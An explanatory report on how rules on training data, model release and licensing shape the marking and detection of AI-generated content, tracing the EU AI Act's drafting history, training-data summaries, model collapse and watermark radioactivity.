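# How rules on training data, model release and licensing affect the detection and labelling of AI-generated content

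## From training data to a published image: who can mark or detect AI content, and when

AI-generated content is text, images, audio or video that a trained computer model has produced or substantially altered. People often cannot tell it from a photograph or a recorded voice, and a growing number of governments want it to be recognisable. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, lists laws with this aim in the European Union, China, South Korea and California. These laws mostly place duties on companies, and several companies may contribute to a single picture. A duty can apply to the training data, the training itself, the terms of the model's release, the product built around the model, or whoever publishes the result. Its effect depends on what the company at that stage can do.

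The US standards institute NIST (2024), in *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content*, divides the life of a synthetic image into creation, publication and consumption. An account of rules on training data and model release has to start earlier, before any image exists.

### The chain behind one advertisement

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a travel agency advertises a seaside hotel on a social network with a photorealistic image of a wide, empty, white beach. The real beach is narrow and stony.

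The image goes back to a developer that copied a vast number of captioned pictures from the web and trained a generative model on them. Training produces a file of numbers, the weights, which turn a written request into an image. The photographers whose pictures the developer copied come first in the chain and can do the least. A photographer can sign her own photographs as genuine, but the signature does not carry over into what the model later produces. The developer can do more, such as planting a hidden pattern in the training pictures. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) note in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* that researchers have shown such a pattern can reappear in the output. The developer also benefits from marks at this stage, because training on AI output can make a model worse and marked pictures are easier to leave out.

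The developer then chooses how to release the model. It could keep the weights on its own computers and sell access over the internet, in which case it could mark every image as it was generated. In this example it publishes the weights for anyone to download and run, making this an open-weight model. From then on the developer neither sees nor controls what people generate, as Srinivasan (2024) explains in *Detecting AI fingerprints*. If a separate piece of code adds the mark, a user can switch it off by deleting a few lines. The developer can still try to train a mark into the weights, publish a tool for detecting it and write conditions into the licence. It cannot attach information to an image file that does not exist yet, and it does not know about the planned hotel advertisement.

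A second party, the fine-tuner, downloads the weights and trains them further on resort photography. It can keep the developer's marking code or drop it. The extra training also changes the weights that would hold any built-in mark. The fine-tuner then uploads its version to a model host, a site such as Hugging Face from which others can download models. The host can refuse to list a model that leaves its output unmarked, or take one down, but it cannot recall copies people have already downloaded. Rijsbosch and colleagues point out that Hugging Face also lets visitors generate images directly on some model pages, which makes it hard to say whether the host or the model's owner is supplying the product.

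A third company builds an app around the fine-tuned model, with a text box, a payment page and a download button. The app is the first generative system in the chain, meaning a product that an ordinary customer can use. The app company is also the first to hold the picture, so it can take nearly every marking or detection measure, including attaching metadata, embedding a watermark, keeping a copy and offering a button that prints "AI" in the corner. It may lack the skill or money to do so, or the motive, since customers often want images without any sign of their origin. A mark that the developer uses in its own products does not automatically come with the model. Restricting visible labels to deceptive images is even harder for a small firm, because it would need software to identify the requests that are likely to deceive.

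Unlike anyone upstream, the travel agency knows that this picture will stand in for a real beach. It can label the picture as AI-generated or say so in the caption. If it takes a screenshot instead of using the download button, out of habit or on purpose, it loses any metadata the app attached. It cannot see an imperceptible watermark, so it has to take the app company's word that one is there or run a detector.

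The social network is a distribution platform, a service through which content reaches people. It can read any marks still present at upload and show a notice beside the picture, where viewers will see it. But many networks themselves strip metadata from uploads to save bandwidth and protect privacy. A watermark helps the network only if it has the matching detector, and each detector covers one developer's marks, so the network may have to run many detectors on every upload. If the picture carries no mark, the network can only judge from the pixels. If the network shows no notice, the viewer can only use a public checking tool or examine the picture herself.

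The EU's AI Act has its own names for these roles. A provider develops a model or system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The developer is the provider of the original model, and the app company is the provider of the system. The app company is also a downstream provider, because its system uses someone else's model. The travel agency is a deployer, meaning someone who uses an AI system under their own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes.

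### Ways to mark a picture, and ways to check it

A marking is a machine-readable sign that the generating side adds in or on the content to show that it comes from AI. A label is a notice that people can see or hear. The "AI" in the corner of the beach picture is a label, and anyone can crop it off or paste the same letters onto a genuine photograph. Markings are meant to be harder to remove or fake.

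**Signed metadata** is information attached to a file with a cryptographic signature that reveals tampering. The best-known standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. The app company writes a record ("made with this tool, on this date"), adds a hash, which is a short code computed from the exact contents of the picture, and signs both with a secret key. A checker confirms that the signature belongs to a signer on a trusted list and recomputes the hash to see whether the picture has changed. Because the standard is open, anyone with the free software can do this. The method needs a well-guarded key and a trustworthy signer. As Young and colleagues stress, a valid signature proves who made a statement and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the statement is true. The guarantee is also weaker when signing happens on a personal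 computer, because the owner can tamper with the signing program. The record survives only if every tool that handles the file preserves it, and taking a screenshot removes it.

A **watermark** is a signal hidden in the content itself. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which Google runs each finished image through an encoder, a neural network that changes the pixels too slightly for people to notice, and a matching decoder later recovers the signal. Because the encoder works on finished images, it can mark images from any model. Other schemes add the watermark during generation. Many image models start from random static and refine it step by step into a picture, so a developer can hide a pattern in the static. Checking for the pattern requires access to the model, because the process has to be run backwards. Text offers less room for a watermark. A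 language model can favour certain words in a secret pattern, and a detector can check whether those words appear suspiciously often, but this works only where the model has a choice of words. Srinivasan points out that a children's story is easy to watermark, while a recital of the Declaration of Independence can't carry a pattern because it has only one correct wording.

A good image watermark survives compression, resizing and moderate cropping, and often a screenshot, but a determined attacker can sometimes remove it. If the operator lets everyone use the decoder, an attacker can keep making small edits until it no longer detects the watermark. Limiting the number of queries makes this harder but does not prevent it. If the operator keeps the decoder private instead, outsiders have to take the operator's word for whether an image is watermarked.

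With **fingerprinting**, the app company computes a compact descriptor of each image it generates and stores it in a database, leaving the image unchanged. A checker computes the descriptor of a suspect image and looks for a close match. Unlike the hash in signed metadata, this descriptor is meant to stay the same after small changes such as a new file format or a lower resolution. There is no mark to strip, but an attacker can alter an image subtly so that the match fails, and two quite different images may happen to share a descriptor. **Logging** is a simpler method in which the operator stores the exact output, usually text, and searches it later. Both methods need someone to record the content when it is made, and only people with access to that record can check against it. Logging also reduces privacy, since the operator has to keep what its customers produced. Neither method can detect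 an image that someone generates at home from downloaded weights and never reports to a database.

**Forensic detection** needs no cooperation from the generating side. An analyst or, more often, a trained classifier judges from the content alone whether AI made it. The EU's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), a guide for companies that have to meet the EU's marking duty, defines it as detection that needs no prior marking. It is therefore the only method available when a picture comes from an open-weight model with its marks switched off. Anyone can in principle run it on any content, but detectors need constant retraining as generators improve, heavy editing can defeat them, and attackers who can query a detector freely learn how to fool it. Gowal and colleagues also note that even a perfect detector of AI images would not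 necessarily establish which model or company an image came from.

The methods can compensate for each other's weaknesses. A watermark can hold a short identifier that points to a stored copy of the signed record, so a checker can recover the record after a social network has stripped it from the picture. Young and colleagues treat the result as high-confidence only if the picture's hash still matches the one in the record. If the hashes differ, the picture has changed since it was signed, and the watermark alone cannot show how much.

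### Two kinds of error

A detector can make two kinds of error. In a false positive, it flags genuine work as AI-generated, which hurts the photographer who took a real picture or the student whose honest essay a teacher rejects. In a false negative, it misses an AI image and leaves the viewer believing that the scene is real.

A single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish false positives from false negatives. Srinivasan gives the example of an inbox in which 1% of messages are spam, where a filter that never flags anything is 99% accurate but useless. The same problem arises if users upload a million pictures a day to a social network, 100,000 of them AI-generated, and the network's detector misclassifies 5% of AI images and 5% of genuine photographs. It catches 95,000 AI images and misses 5,000, but it also flags 45,000 genuine photographs, so nearly a third of its warnings are wrong. If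 the false positive rate were 0.1% and the detector still caught 95% of AI images, it would wrongly flag 900 photographs, and fewer than 1% of its warnings would be wrong.

The operator sets how strong the evidence must be before the detector flags an image. A stricter threshold flags fewer genuine photographs but misses more AI images. Engineers therefore fix the false positive rate first, then measure how many AI images the detector catches. Gowal and colleagues compare watermarks at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

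Changing a detection threshold cannot stop people from misreading watermark results. A watermark decoder tests for one particular mark. If the beach picture never had that mark, "no mark found" is a correct result, but a viewer who takes it to mean "real photograph" is still wrong. Young and colleagues describe the reverse problem, in which an attacker uses an AI tool to retouch a trivial part of a real photograph and lets the tool accurately mark the file as AI-modified. A crude checker then displays "AI", and the attacker can dismiss a genuine event as fake. Young and colleagues also note that as forensic detectors improve, people trust them more, so the remaining misses do more damage.

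### Three things called licensing

"Licensing" means different things at different points in the chain. A model licence is the contract under which the developer lets the fine-tuner and the app company use, change or pass on the model. It can forbid them to remove marks, but someone has to notice a breach and pursue it, and a person who ignores the terms still has working weights. State licensing is a rule that a model or service needs official permission or registration before release. A government can use it to make a working mark or detector a condition of entering the market.

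A copyright licence for training lets the developer copy a photographer's or picture agency's works into the training data. It sets out what the developer may use and perhaps what it must pay. The licence does not by itself put a mark on the beach picture, and a model trained only on licensed images can produce unmarked output just as a model trained on scraped images can.

In this chain, the developer could build in a mark that is hard to remove, but it never sees the finished image. The app company handles every image but may be too small to mark them well. Only the travel agency knows what the image is for, and it has the clearest reason not to disclose that the image is AI-generated. The network shows the image to viewers but depends on the information the others left in the file. Which of these actors should the law regulate, and what should it require them to do?

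## How the EU AI Act divided duties between models, systems and users, 2021 to 2024

EU lawmakers changed how the AI Act divided duties several times between April 2021 and June 2024. The European Commission wrote the first draft. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, in which the member states' governments sit, each adopted its own version. Negotiators from the three institutions then worked out a common text in meetings known as trilogues. The Commission had proposed a single duty for generated content, which required whoever used an AI system to make a deepfake to say so. The final Act has separate duties for developers of general-purpose AI models (models that can do many tasks and go into many products), for companies that supply generative systems, and for deployers.

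### The first draft: users disclose deepfakes

On 21 April 2021, the European Commission proposed rules that sorted AI systems by their intended use. The proposal would ban a few uses, set strict requirements for "high-risk" ones such as screening job applicants, and leave most others alone. Its rule on deepfakes, Article 52(3), would require users of an AI system to disclose that image, audio or video content was artificial if it resembled real people, objects, places or events and would "falsely appear to a person to be authentic". The Commission used "users" to mean those operating the system, whom the final Act calls deployers. The travel agency with the AI-generated beach would have had to disclose that the image was artificial, because the hotel's beach is a real place.

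The developer of the image model and the company behind the app had no such duty. Article 52(1) required providers to make sure people knew when they were dealing with an AI system such as a chatbot, but when somebody copies text from a chat window and posts it elsewhere, the notice is not included. The Commission also wrote no rules for general-purpose models. These were hard to classify because duties depended on intended use, and general-purpose models have no particular one.

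MediaLaws' *Regulating Deep Fakes in the Proposed AI Act* listed enforcement as one of the concerns about the disclosure duty. A person who makes a fake to deceive others has the least reason to label it. Without a machine-readable mark in the file, an authority would have had to detect the fake by other means.

### The Council adds general-purpose systems

The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, but work on its rules for general-purpose AI had begun before the release. Successive Council presidencies, which rotate among member states every six months, had been drafting them. According to Tech Policy Press' *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk*, the Czech presidency went further than its predecessors, proposing that high-risk general-purpose AI should meet all the obligations of high-risk systems.

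The version the Council adopted let the Commission adjust the requirements later through implementing acts, detailed rules that the Commission can adopt without reopening the law. Bitkom (2022), the German digital industry's association, objected that the EU's administration should not decide such a central question, given the possible consequences for companies.

These rules did not help with marking or detecting AI-generated content. The Council was concerned that someone might build a general-purpose system into a high-risk product such as a hiring tool. It left the duty to disclose deepfakes with users and replaced the Commission's broad exemption for free expression and the arts with a narrower one for "evidently creative, satirical, artistic or fictional" works.

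### Parliament turns to the model

ChatGPT then changed the debate. Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023), a law firm's account of the negotiations, describes how quickly the chatbot and the models behind it spread. Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to its summary of the vote, *Artificial Intelligence Act*. It kept the Commission's basic approach but added duties for "foundation models", according to Sidley's *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* (2023). PYMNTS's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* defines these as models that developers train on very varied data, without one use in mind, and that others can adapt to many different jobs.

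These duties stood in a new Article 28b and applied whatever the model's risk category. In paragraph 4 the European Parliament added three more for providers of generative foundation models, and for companies that turned a foundation model into a generative system:

- **Transparency.** They had to comply with Article 52(1), the rule about telling people that they are dealing with an AI system. In a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the head of an EU law, Parliament wrote of making clear that the content itself came from AI. The binding paragraph did not mention a machine-readable mark, and a provider could have argued that a banner in the chat window was enough.
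- **Safeguards.** They had to train the model, and where applicable design it, with "adequate safeguards against the generation of content in breach of Union law". This might stop a model from producing a defamatory picture. It would not help anyone recognise the lawful pictures the model did produce.
- **Training data.** They had to publish "a sufficiently detailed summary of the use of training data protected under copyright law".

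The demand for a summary arose from a dispute over copyright. Since 2019, EU law had allowed rights holders to opt their works out of a general exception for text and data mining. But a photographer who had opted out could hardly check whether a developer had complied, because developers did not have to disclose what they trained on.

Parliament also extended the deepfake rule to text, required a clearly visible label and wanted the label to name the person behind the content whenever possible. But it narrowed the definition of a deepfake to depictions of people appearing to say or do things they had not said or done, so scenes without people would no longer have needed a label.

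### Autumn 2023: the marking duty moves twice

Spain drafted the compromises while it held the Council's presidency in the second half of 2023. It first outlined them in a negotiating paper of 17 October, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). The presidency proposed that developers of foundation models should show that they had respected copyright opt-outs and publish a summary of their training content. It argued that existing copyright law needed provisions to be enforceable against such models.

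The same paper treated marking as a separate duty for a different group, the providers of AI systems that generate output. They would have to make the output detectable as artificial. The presidency justified this by citing the possible effect of generated content on the "information ecosystem". It wanted wording that did not prescribe a technology, because there was no settled way to mark machine-written text.

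The trilogue of 24 October ended without a deal on foundation models, and opposition to any binding rules for them grew stronger in November. France, Germany and Italy argued in a joint paper that the risks lay in how people applied AI systems "rather than in the technology itself". They wanted the law to cover general-purpose systems and their uses, and a code of conduct to cover the models, Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI, France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules* reported. Under the code, developers would publish data sheets describing the model, the results of bias studies and the intended uses. Taylor Wessing (2023) attributed the three governments' position to pressure from their domestic AI companies and thought it could endanger the whole Act. Another technical meeting on 27 November made no progress on foundation models, according to Agence Europe's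 *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*.

The next day the presidency circulated a second Council of the EU paper, a draft that went against the three governments' argument. It required model providers to adopt a copyright policy, publish a training summary and ensure that their models' outputs were "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The draft moved the marking duty from the system to the model. A developer that released open weights would have had to ensure that images it never saw were marked, although only "as far as this is technically feasible".

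On 1 December the presidency of the Council of the EU issued a correction to its draft of Article 52. The text now used the term "deployers" for those who had to label deepfakes. Deployers would also have to disclose that a text was AI-generated if it was published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a human had reviewed it and someone held editorial responsibility for it. The correction also added a sentence allowing the Commission to encourage codes of practice on detecting and labelling generated content. The 2026 *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* developed from that idea.

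Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December after three days of talks (Council of the EU, *Artificial intelligence act*, 2023). The agreed text returned the marking duty to the providers of systems. The presidency's analysis of the deal, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), does not include marking in its list of duties on model providers and gives no reason for the change. Perhaps it was a concession to the governments that wanted rules for systems and not for models, though a limited one, because model providers kept the documentation and training-data duties. It is just as plausible that the reason was practical, since whoever runs the system has the finished output and can mark it.

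France kept objecting into 2024 that the copyright transparency rule was too broad and the threshold for the most heavily regulated models too low. It gave way on both points before the member states' ambassadors approved the text on 2 February, as Open Future's *Compromise text approved by the Member States* (2024) reports. Parliament endorsed the Act on 13 March and the Council on 21 May, and it appeared in the Official Journal on 12 July.

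The table shows who had each duty in each version.

| Version | Public disclosure of training data | Machine-readable marking of output | Visible label or disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | Nobody | Nobody | Users, for deepfakes |
| Council, December 2022 | Nobody | Nobody | Users, for deepfakes |
| Parliament, June 2023 | Providers of generative foundation models, for copyrighted data | Nobody explicitly | Users, for deepfakes of people, including text |
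| Presidency outline, 17 October 2023 | Providers of foundation models | Providers of generative systems | Not part of the outline |
| Presidency drafts, 28 November and 1 December 2023 | Providers of general-purpose models | Providers of general-purpose models | Deployers, for deepfakes and public-interest text |
| December 2023 deal and final Act | Providers of general-purpose models, Article 53(1)(d) | Providers of generative systems, Article 50(2) | Deployers, for deepfakes and public-interest text, Article 50(4) |

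### The final division of labour

The article numbers changed once more before publication, and Article 52 became Article 50. Article 53 of the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to downstream providers, adopt a copyright policy and publish a "sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training". The summary covers training content in general. Parliament's version had covered only copyrighted material, which would have forced developers to work out which of their training items were under copyright.

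Parliament proposed requiring safeguards against illegal output, but the final Act does not impose them as a general duty on generative models. The October outline had left open whether the safeguards should apply to the model or the system, and neither the November list of duties for all general-purpose models nor Article 53 includes them.

Article 50(2) requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to ensure that the output is marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as AI-generated. Under Article 50(4), deployers of a system that produces a deepfake "shall disclose that the content has been artificially generated or manipulated". The final definition of a deepfake again covers objects and places as well as people.

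In the beach picture example, the developer of the open-weight model therefore has to publish a training summary but does not have to mark anything. The fine-tuner has no marking duty either, as long as it offers only weights. The app company must mark the picture, and the travel agency must label it. A company such as OpenAI, which develops a model and also sells a chatbot built on it, has both data and marking duties.

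### What followed from separating data and marking

The app company now has to mark its output whether or not the model's developer has made that easy. The negotiators noted in a recital that marking techniques can also work at the level of the model, which would help downstream providers comply, but a recital creates no legal duty. Article 53(1)(b) obliges the developer to give downstream providers the information they need to meet their own obligations, and an app company could argue that this includes telling it about any watermark in the model. Article 53 does not require the developer to add a watermark. The Act's list of minimum information includes the model's licence, its input and output formats and the provenance of its training data, but does not mention marks or detectors. Many open-source developers are exempt from providing even this information.

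The training summary describes in general terms what a model was trained on, so nobody can use it to tell whether the model made a particular picture. Under the draft of 28 November, the company that planned the model's training would also have had to plan how to mark the model's output.

The division also leaves cases in which no company has to mark anything. A person who downloads open weights, runs them at home with her own software and makes pictures for private purposes is not a deployer, and the developer has supplied a model, not a system. One of her pictures could later spread unmarked without any company breaking the Act. The November draft would have made the developer responsible, though the user could still have deleted any separate marking code.

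The Act can also require marking without requiring disclosure about training data. Article 50(2) applies to all systems that generate synthetic content, including those whose model has a single narrow purpose. A company selling a voice-cloning tool built on such a model must mark the recordings, but nobody has to publish a summary of the voices in the training data.

The AI Office, a body within the Commission, enforces the duties on models, and national market surveillance authorities generally enforce those on systems. Under the 2024 text, the AI Office also supervises a system if the same company developed both the system and the general-purpose model it runs on. The AI Office would therefore check the marks on output from OpenAI's own chatbot, while a national authority would check those from a small app built on another developer's model. A national investigator who finds unmarked pictures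 from such an app may need to know how the model works, but the model's developer answers to the AI Office.

The duties also started at different times. The negotiators gave model providers 12 months from the Act's entry into force on 1 August 2024, and system providers and deployers 24 months. Developers releasing new models therefore had to publish training summaries a year before anyone had to mark output. An amending law, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), later gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking duty.

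Article 50 places no duty on distribution platforms, and the AI Act does not itself require a social network to look for the app company's mark or show viewers what it finds. The Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online services, already requires very large platforms and search engines to identify and reduce the risks from spreading artificial content. The presidency wrote in a recital to its November draft that marks and labels should help them do this, and the final AI Act contains much the same reasoning.

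## Training-data rules and what they add to detection

Lawmakers wrote the AI Act's data duties mainly for rights holders, but the duties might also help with detection, since knowing what a model was trained on might help someone recognise its output. Marks on AI output might let developers keep it out of later training sets, and a watermark might show that one model was trained on another's output. Rules on data might also provide the examples that forensic detectors need. How well any of this works depends first on what developers have to disclose.

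### The EU's duties on training data

Article 53(1)(c) requires the developer of a general-purpose model to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, particularly with opt-outs. Under Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive, anyone may copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining (automated analysis) unless the rights holder has opted out by expressly reserving that use. On the web, a machine-readable notice is enough. The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026) confirms that a developer needs permission once the rights holder has opted out. If the photographer in the beach example had posted such a notice, the developer would have needed her permission.

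The EU's Court of Justice has yet to rule on how this exception applies to generative models, a question referred to it in a Hungarian case, *Like Company v Google*. The non-binding *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) advised the Court that training involves copying protected works but does not conflict with their normal exploitation or unreasonably harm rights holders. Szpunar also considered the questions about training hypothetical, because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained its Gemini models on the publisher's articles. Publishers can rarely show that their work was used without help from the developer.

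A voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, has a separate chapter on the copyright policy. Signatories promise that the crawlers they use to collect web pages will obey robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner lists what crawlers should leave alone. They also promise to respect other recognised opt-out formats, avoid pirate sites, limit output that infringes copyright and handle complaints. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, describes a further commitment by signatories to publish which crawlers they use and to notify rights holders automatically of changes.

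A robots.txt file covers only the website it is on. If a photographer sells a picture to a hotel, the hotel decides what crawlers may do with the copy on its site. The Commission has therefore been studying a registry of opt-outs that would use fingerprints to identify works, as some companies do to identify their own AI output. An opt-out in the registry would apply wherever the picture appeared.

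The second duty, in Article 53(1)(d), is to publish a summary of the training content. Developers have to use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which covers every stage from initial training to fine-tuning. The required detail varies with the data source.

| Type of data | What the developer must disclose |
|---|---|
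| Public datasets | A name and link for each large dataset, meaning one with over 3% of all the public data of its kind (text, images and so on); a general description of the rest |
| Commercially licensed data | Whether the developer has licences, and for which kinds of media |
| Other private datasets | Names if they are publicly known; otherwise a general description |
| Scraped data | The crawlers' names, purposes and behaviour, the collection period, the types of site, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content taken |
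| User data | Whether the developer trained on it, and which of its services it came from |
| Synthetic data made for training | The names of the general-purpose models that generated it, or a description of models that are not on the market |

Smaller companies can list the top 5% of scraped domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Developers report the overall amount of data by ticking one of three ranges, which for images are under a million, a million to a billion, and over a billion. Open Future, a European think tank, criticises the ranges as too broad in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*. It had proposed precise figures for size and composition.

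The form does not require a list of individual works, and the AI Office will not check whether a developer used a particular work. The Office can check whether the form was filled in correctly, and can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Open-source developers must fill in the form too. A company that modifies someone else's model enough to become a provider has to name the original model and describe only the data it added. Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the market before August 2025.

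### What developers have published so far

In the first few months after the duty took effect in August 2025, the largest developers published almost nothing in this form. According to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, OpenAI and Google described the training data for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 only very briefly in the documents accompanying those models. Mistral did much the same.

For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for published summaries in January 2026. They found four, plus a Microsoft document with a similar structure, and none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. They divided the form into 242 items and scored each 0, 0.5 or 1, weighted by importance. They then averaged these scores to rate transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and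 usefulness (whether people can find, understand and act on it). The Swiss model family Apertus did best, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Microsoft's document for Phi-4 got 33% and 25%.

A high score shows that a developer filled in the form well, which may not require much information. Bria, an image-model company that reported training only on licensed data, scored 87% and 95%, and the form requires little information about licensed data. The scoring also cannot reveal omissions that nobody outside the company knows about.

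More summaries appeared as the AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. That month the research group behind the scoring reported mostly C grades for transparency and C- to D for usefulness (AI Accountability Lab, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). No developer had listed the websites it crawled, although the form requires this. Many named Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, without giving the version, so nobody could look up which pages they had used. Answers about synthetic data were also often vague.

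The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* lists 80 summaries found by early December and another 46 models that, on its preliminary analysis, needed a summary and had none. The 46 included some of the best-known video and image generators, such as OpenAI's Sora 2, Google's Veo 3.1 and several versions of Black Forest Labs' FLUX.2. Midjourney had published a summary for its image and video models and received a D and a D+. The AI Office sent model developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

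California's AB 2013 has required training-data disclosures since 1 January 2026. It applies to generative systems and services rather than general-purpose models, so it also covers narrow products, such as voice-cloning tools, that the EU duty can leave out. Developers must publish a "high-level summary" of their datasets. It must include the datasets' sources or owners, whether they contain copyrighted or personal material, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and whether it used synthetic data. Unlike the EU, California has no official form and does not require a ranked list of scraped domains. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) found that OpenAI and Anthropic gave broad descriptions that left out details of particular datasets.

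Poor compliance explains only part of this. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), by Stanford researchers, compares data disclosures with nutrition labels and argues that policymakers have paid too little attention to research on what makes such disclosures work.

### Does knowing the training data help anyone recognise output?

Even a perfectly completed EU form would not help a journalist decide whether the empty white beach in the hotel picture is real, because genuine beach photographs come from the same websites as the model's training images.

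A complete list of training pictures would be little better, because most generated pictures are not near-duplicates of any picture on it. If one were, the journalist could find the original and see that someone had copied or altered it, but she would still have to work out whether an AI model or a person with editing software had made the new version.

One entry on the form, where a developer that has modified an existing model must name the original, has some practical value. If an app company says which model it uses, and that model's summary lists a predecessor, an investigator knows whose watermark detector to try first. But the investigator must first know which app made the picture, and the predecessor's watermark may not have survived the modification.

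Builders of forensic detectors could benefit more. A detector learns by comparing AI images with genuine ones. If the genuine ones are mostly holiday snaps and the AI ones mostly fantasy art, it may learn to recognise fantasy subjects rather than signs of AI generation. A builder who knows which public datasets a generator was trained on can choose genuine pictures that resemble its output in subject and style. A dataset's name and link are enough for this, provided the dataset is still available.

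### Keeping AI output out of training sets

Marks on AI output could also help AI developers. As people publish more AI-generated text and images, crawlers collect more of them as training data for the next model. Some researchers expect this to damage later models, an effect they call model collapse.

Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, tested this with a small language model. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, used it to generate a dataset of the same size, and trained the next generation on that text, repeating the process several times. Errors carried over from each generation to the next. Rare material disappeared first, and by the ninth generation a passage about medieval architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits. The damage was much smaller when they kept a tenth of the original articles in each round.

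The main objection is that real developers don't discard their old data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser and colleagues, 2024) tested both replacing the data in each round and adding the new synthetic data to everything collected before. Models of text, images and molecules got worse when the data was replaced, but not when it accumulated. The paper also proves this for linear regression, a simple method of fitting a line to data. If each round replaces the data, the error caused by noise grows in proportion to the number of rounds, *n*. If the data accumulates, round *i* adds only about 1/*i*² as much error as the first, so the total stays below about π²/6 (1.64) times the first round's error, however many rounds follow.

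A bounded error can still make a model worse. In *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) also studied a regression problem and found that even a small fixed share of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. But developers also generate synthetic data on purpose, select the best of it and train on it with good results, which is why the EU form has a section on it. So the threat comes mainly from AI output that nobody has checked, and it seems more likely to lower a model's quality somewhat than to make the model collapse.

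Marks would help a developer find that output. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026), a Meta paper on a text watermark, lists keeping a model from training on its own output as one use. Errors also matter less in filtering training data than on a social network, where a false alarm can discredit an honest photographer. A developer that wrongly discards her picture loses one image out of a billion. It can therefore set its detector to flag anything mildly suspicious, as long as the false alarms do not fall mostly on one language or style.

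The bigger difficulty is that filtering by marks removes only some AI output. A developer can look for its own watermark, but to find other developers' watermarks it would have to run their detectors on billions of files. Many social networks strip signed metadata before a crawler collects the files, and output from open-weight models may never have carried a mark. To exclude the AI output that filtering misses, a developer needs forensic detection or data from before generative models became common.

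EU law does not require any of this filtering. The synthetic-data section of the form covers output that a developer created for training, or had others create, but does not require an estimate of how much AI output was in the scraped pages. The duty to mark AI output may also improve training data, but the data duties do not make anyone mark more of it.

### Detecting that one model learned from another

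The owner of a watermarked model can sometimes tell that another company trained on the model's output, because watermarked text leaves a weak trace in whatever model learns from it. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) calls this effect radioactivity. In the paper's example, Alice owns the watermarked model and suspects that Bob fine-tuned his model on text from hers.

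The main watermark in their tests works on tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model produces one at a time. A secret key and the two preceding tokens determine a pseudo-random "green list" containing a quarter of the vocabulary. Alice's model favours tokens on this list, so its text contains noticeably more green tokens than ordinary text, where the share is about 25%.

Bob's model picks up a slight preference for green tokens, but only after token pairs that it saw in Alice's text, since every pair has its own list. If Alice simply runs her usual detector on Bob's output, most of what she measures is noise. The researchers' test concentrates on the places where a trace is likely:

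1. Alice generates new watermarked text of the kind that Bob probably used, such as English questions and answers. If she has kept the text her model wrote for Bob, she uses that.
2. If Bob has published his weights, she feeds this text through his model and records which token it would predict at each position. If she can only send the model questions, she collects its answers and scores only tokens that follow pairs common in her own watermarked text.
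3. She counts each combination of token pair and next token once, and ignores pairs that the model has already seen in the text she gave it. Otherwise the model could repeat her green tokens back to her and look guilty.
4. She counts the green tokens and calculates how likely so many would be if Bob had never used her text.

The last step is to calculate the p-value, which is the chance that an innocent model would produce at least as many green tokens as Alice found. For such a model, the number of green tokens among *N* scored tokens follows a binomial distribution with probability 0.25, like the number of heads in *N* tosses of a biased coin. With 225,000 tokens, the number the researchers scored for open models, she would expect 56,250 green ones. In a sample this large, about 900 more are enough for a p-value of roughly 1 in 100,000, even though they raise the share only from 25% to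 25.4%, a difference far too small for a reader to notice.

The researchers used Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama-2-chat to generate 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers. They fine-tuned an older Llama model on mixtures in which the watermarked share ranged from zero to 100%.

| | Bob's weights are open | Alice can only query Bob's model |
|---|---|---|
| Alice kept what her model wrote for Bob | p below 10⁻³⁰ with 1% watermarked data | p below 10⁻¹⁰ with 1% |
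| Alice does not know which text Bob used | p below 10⁻⁵ with 5% | p below 10⁻⁵ with 10% |

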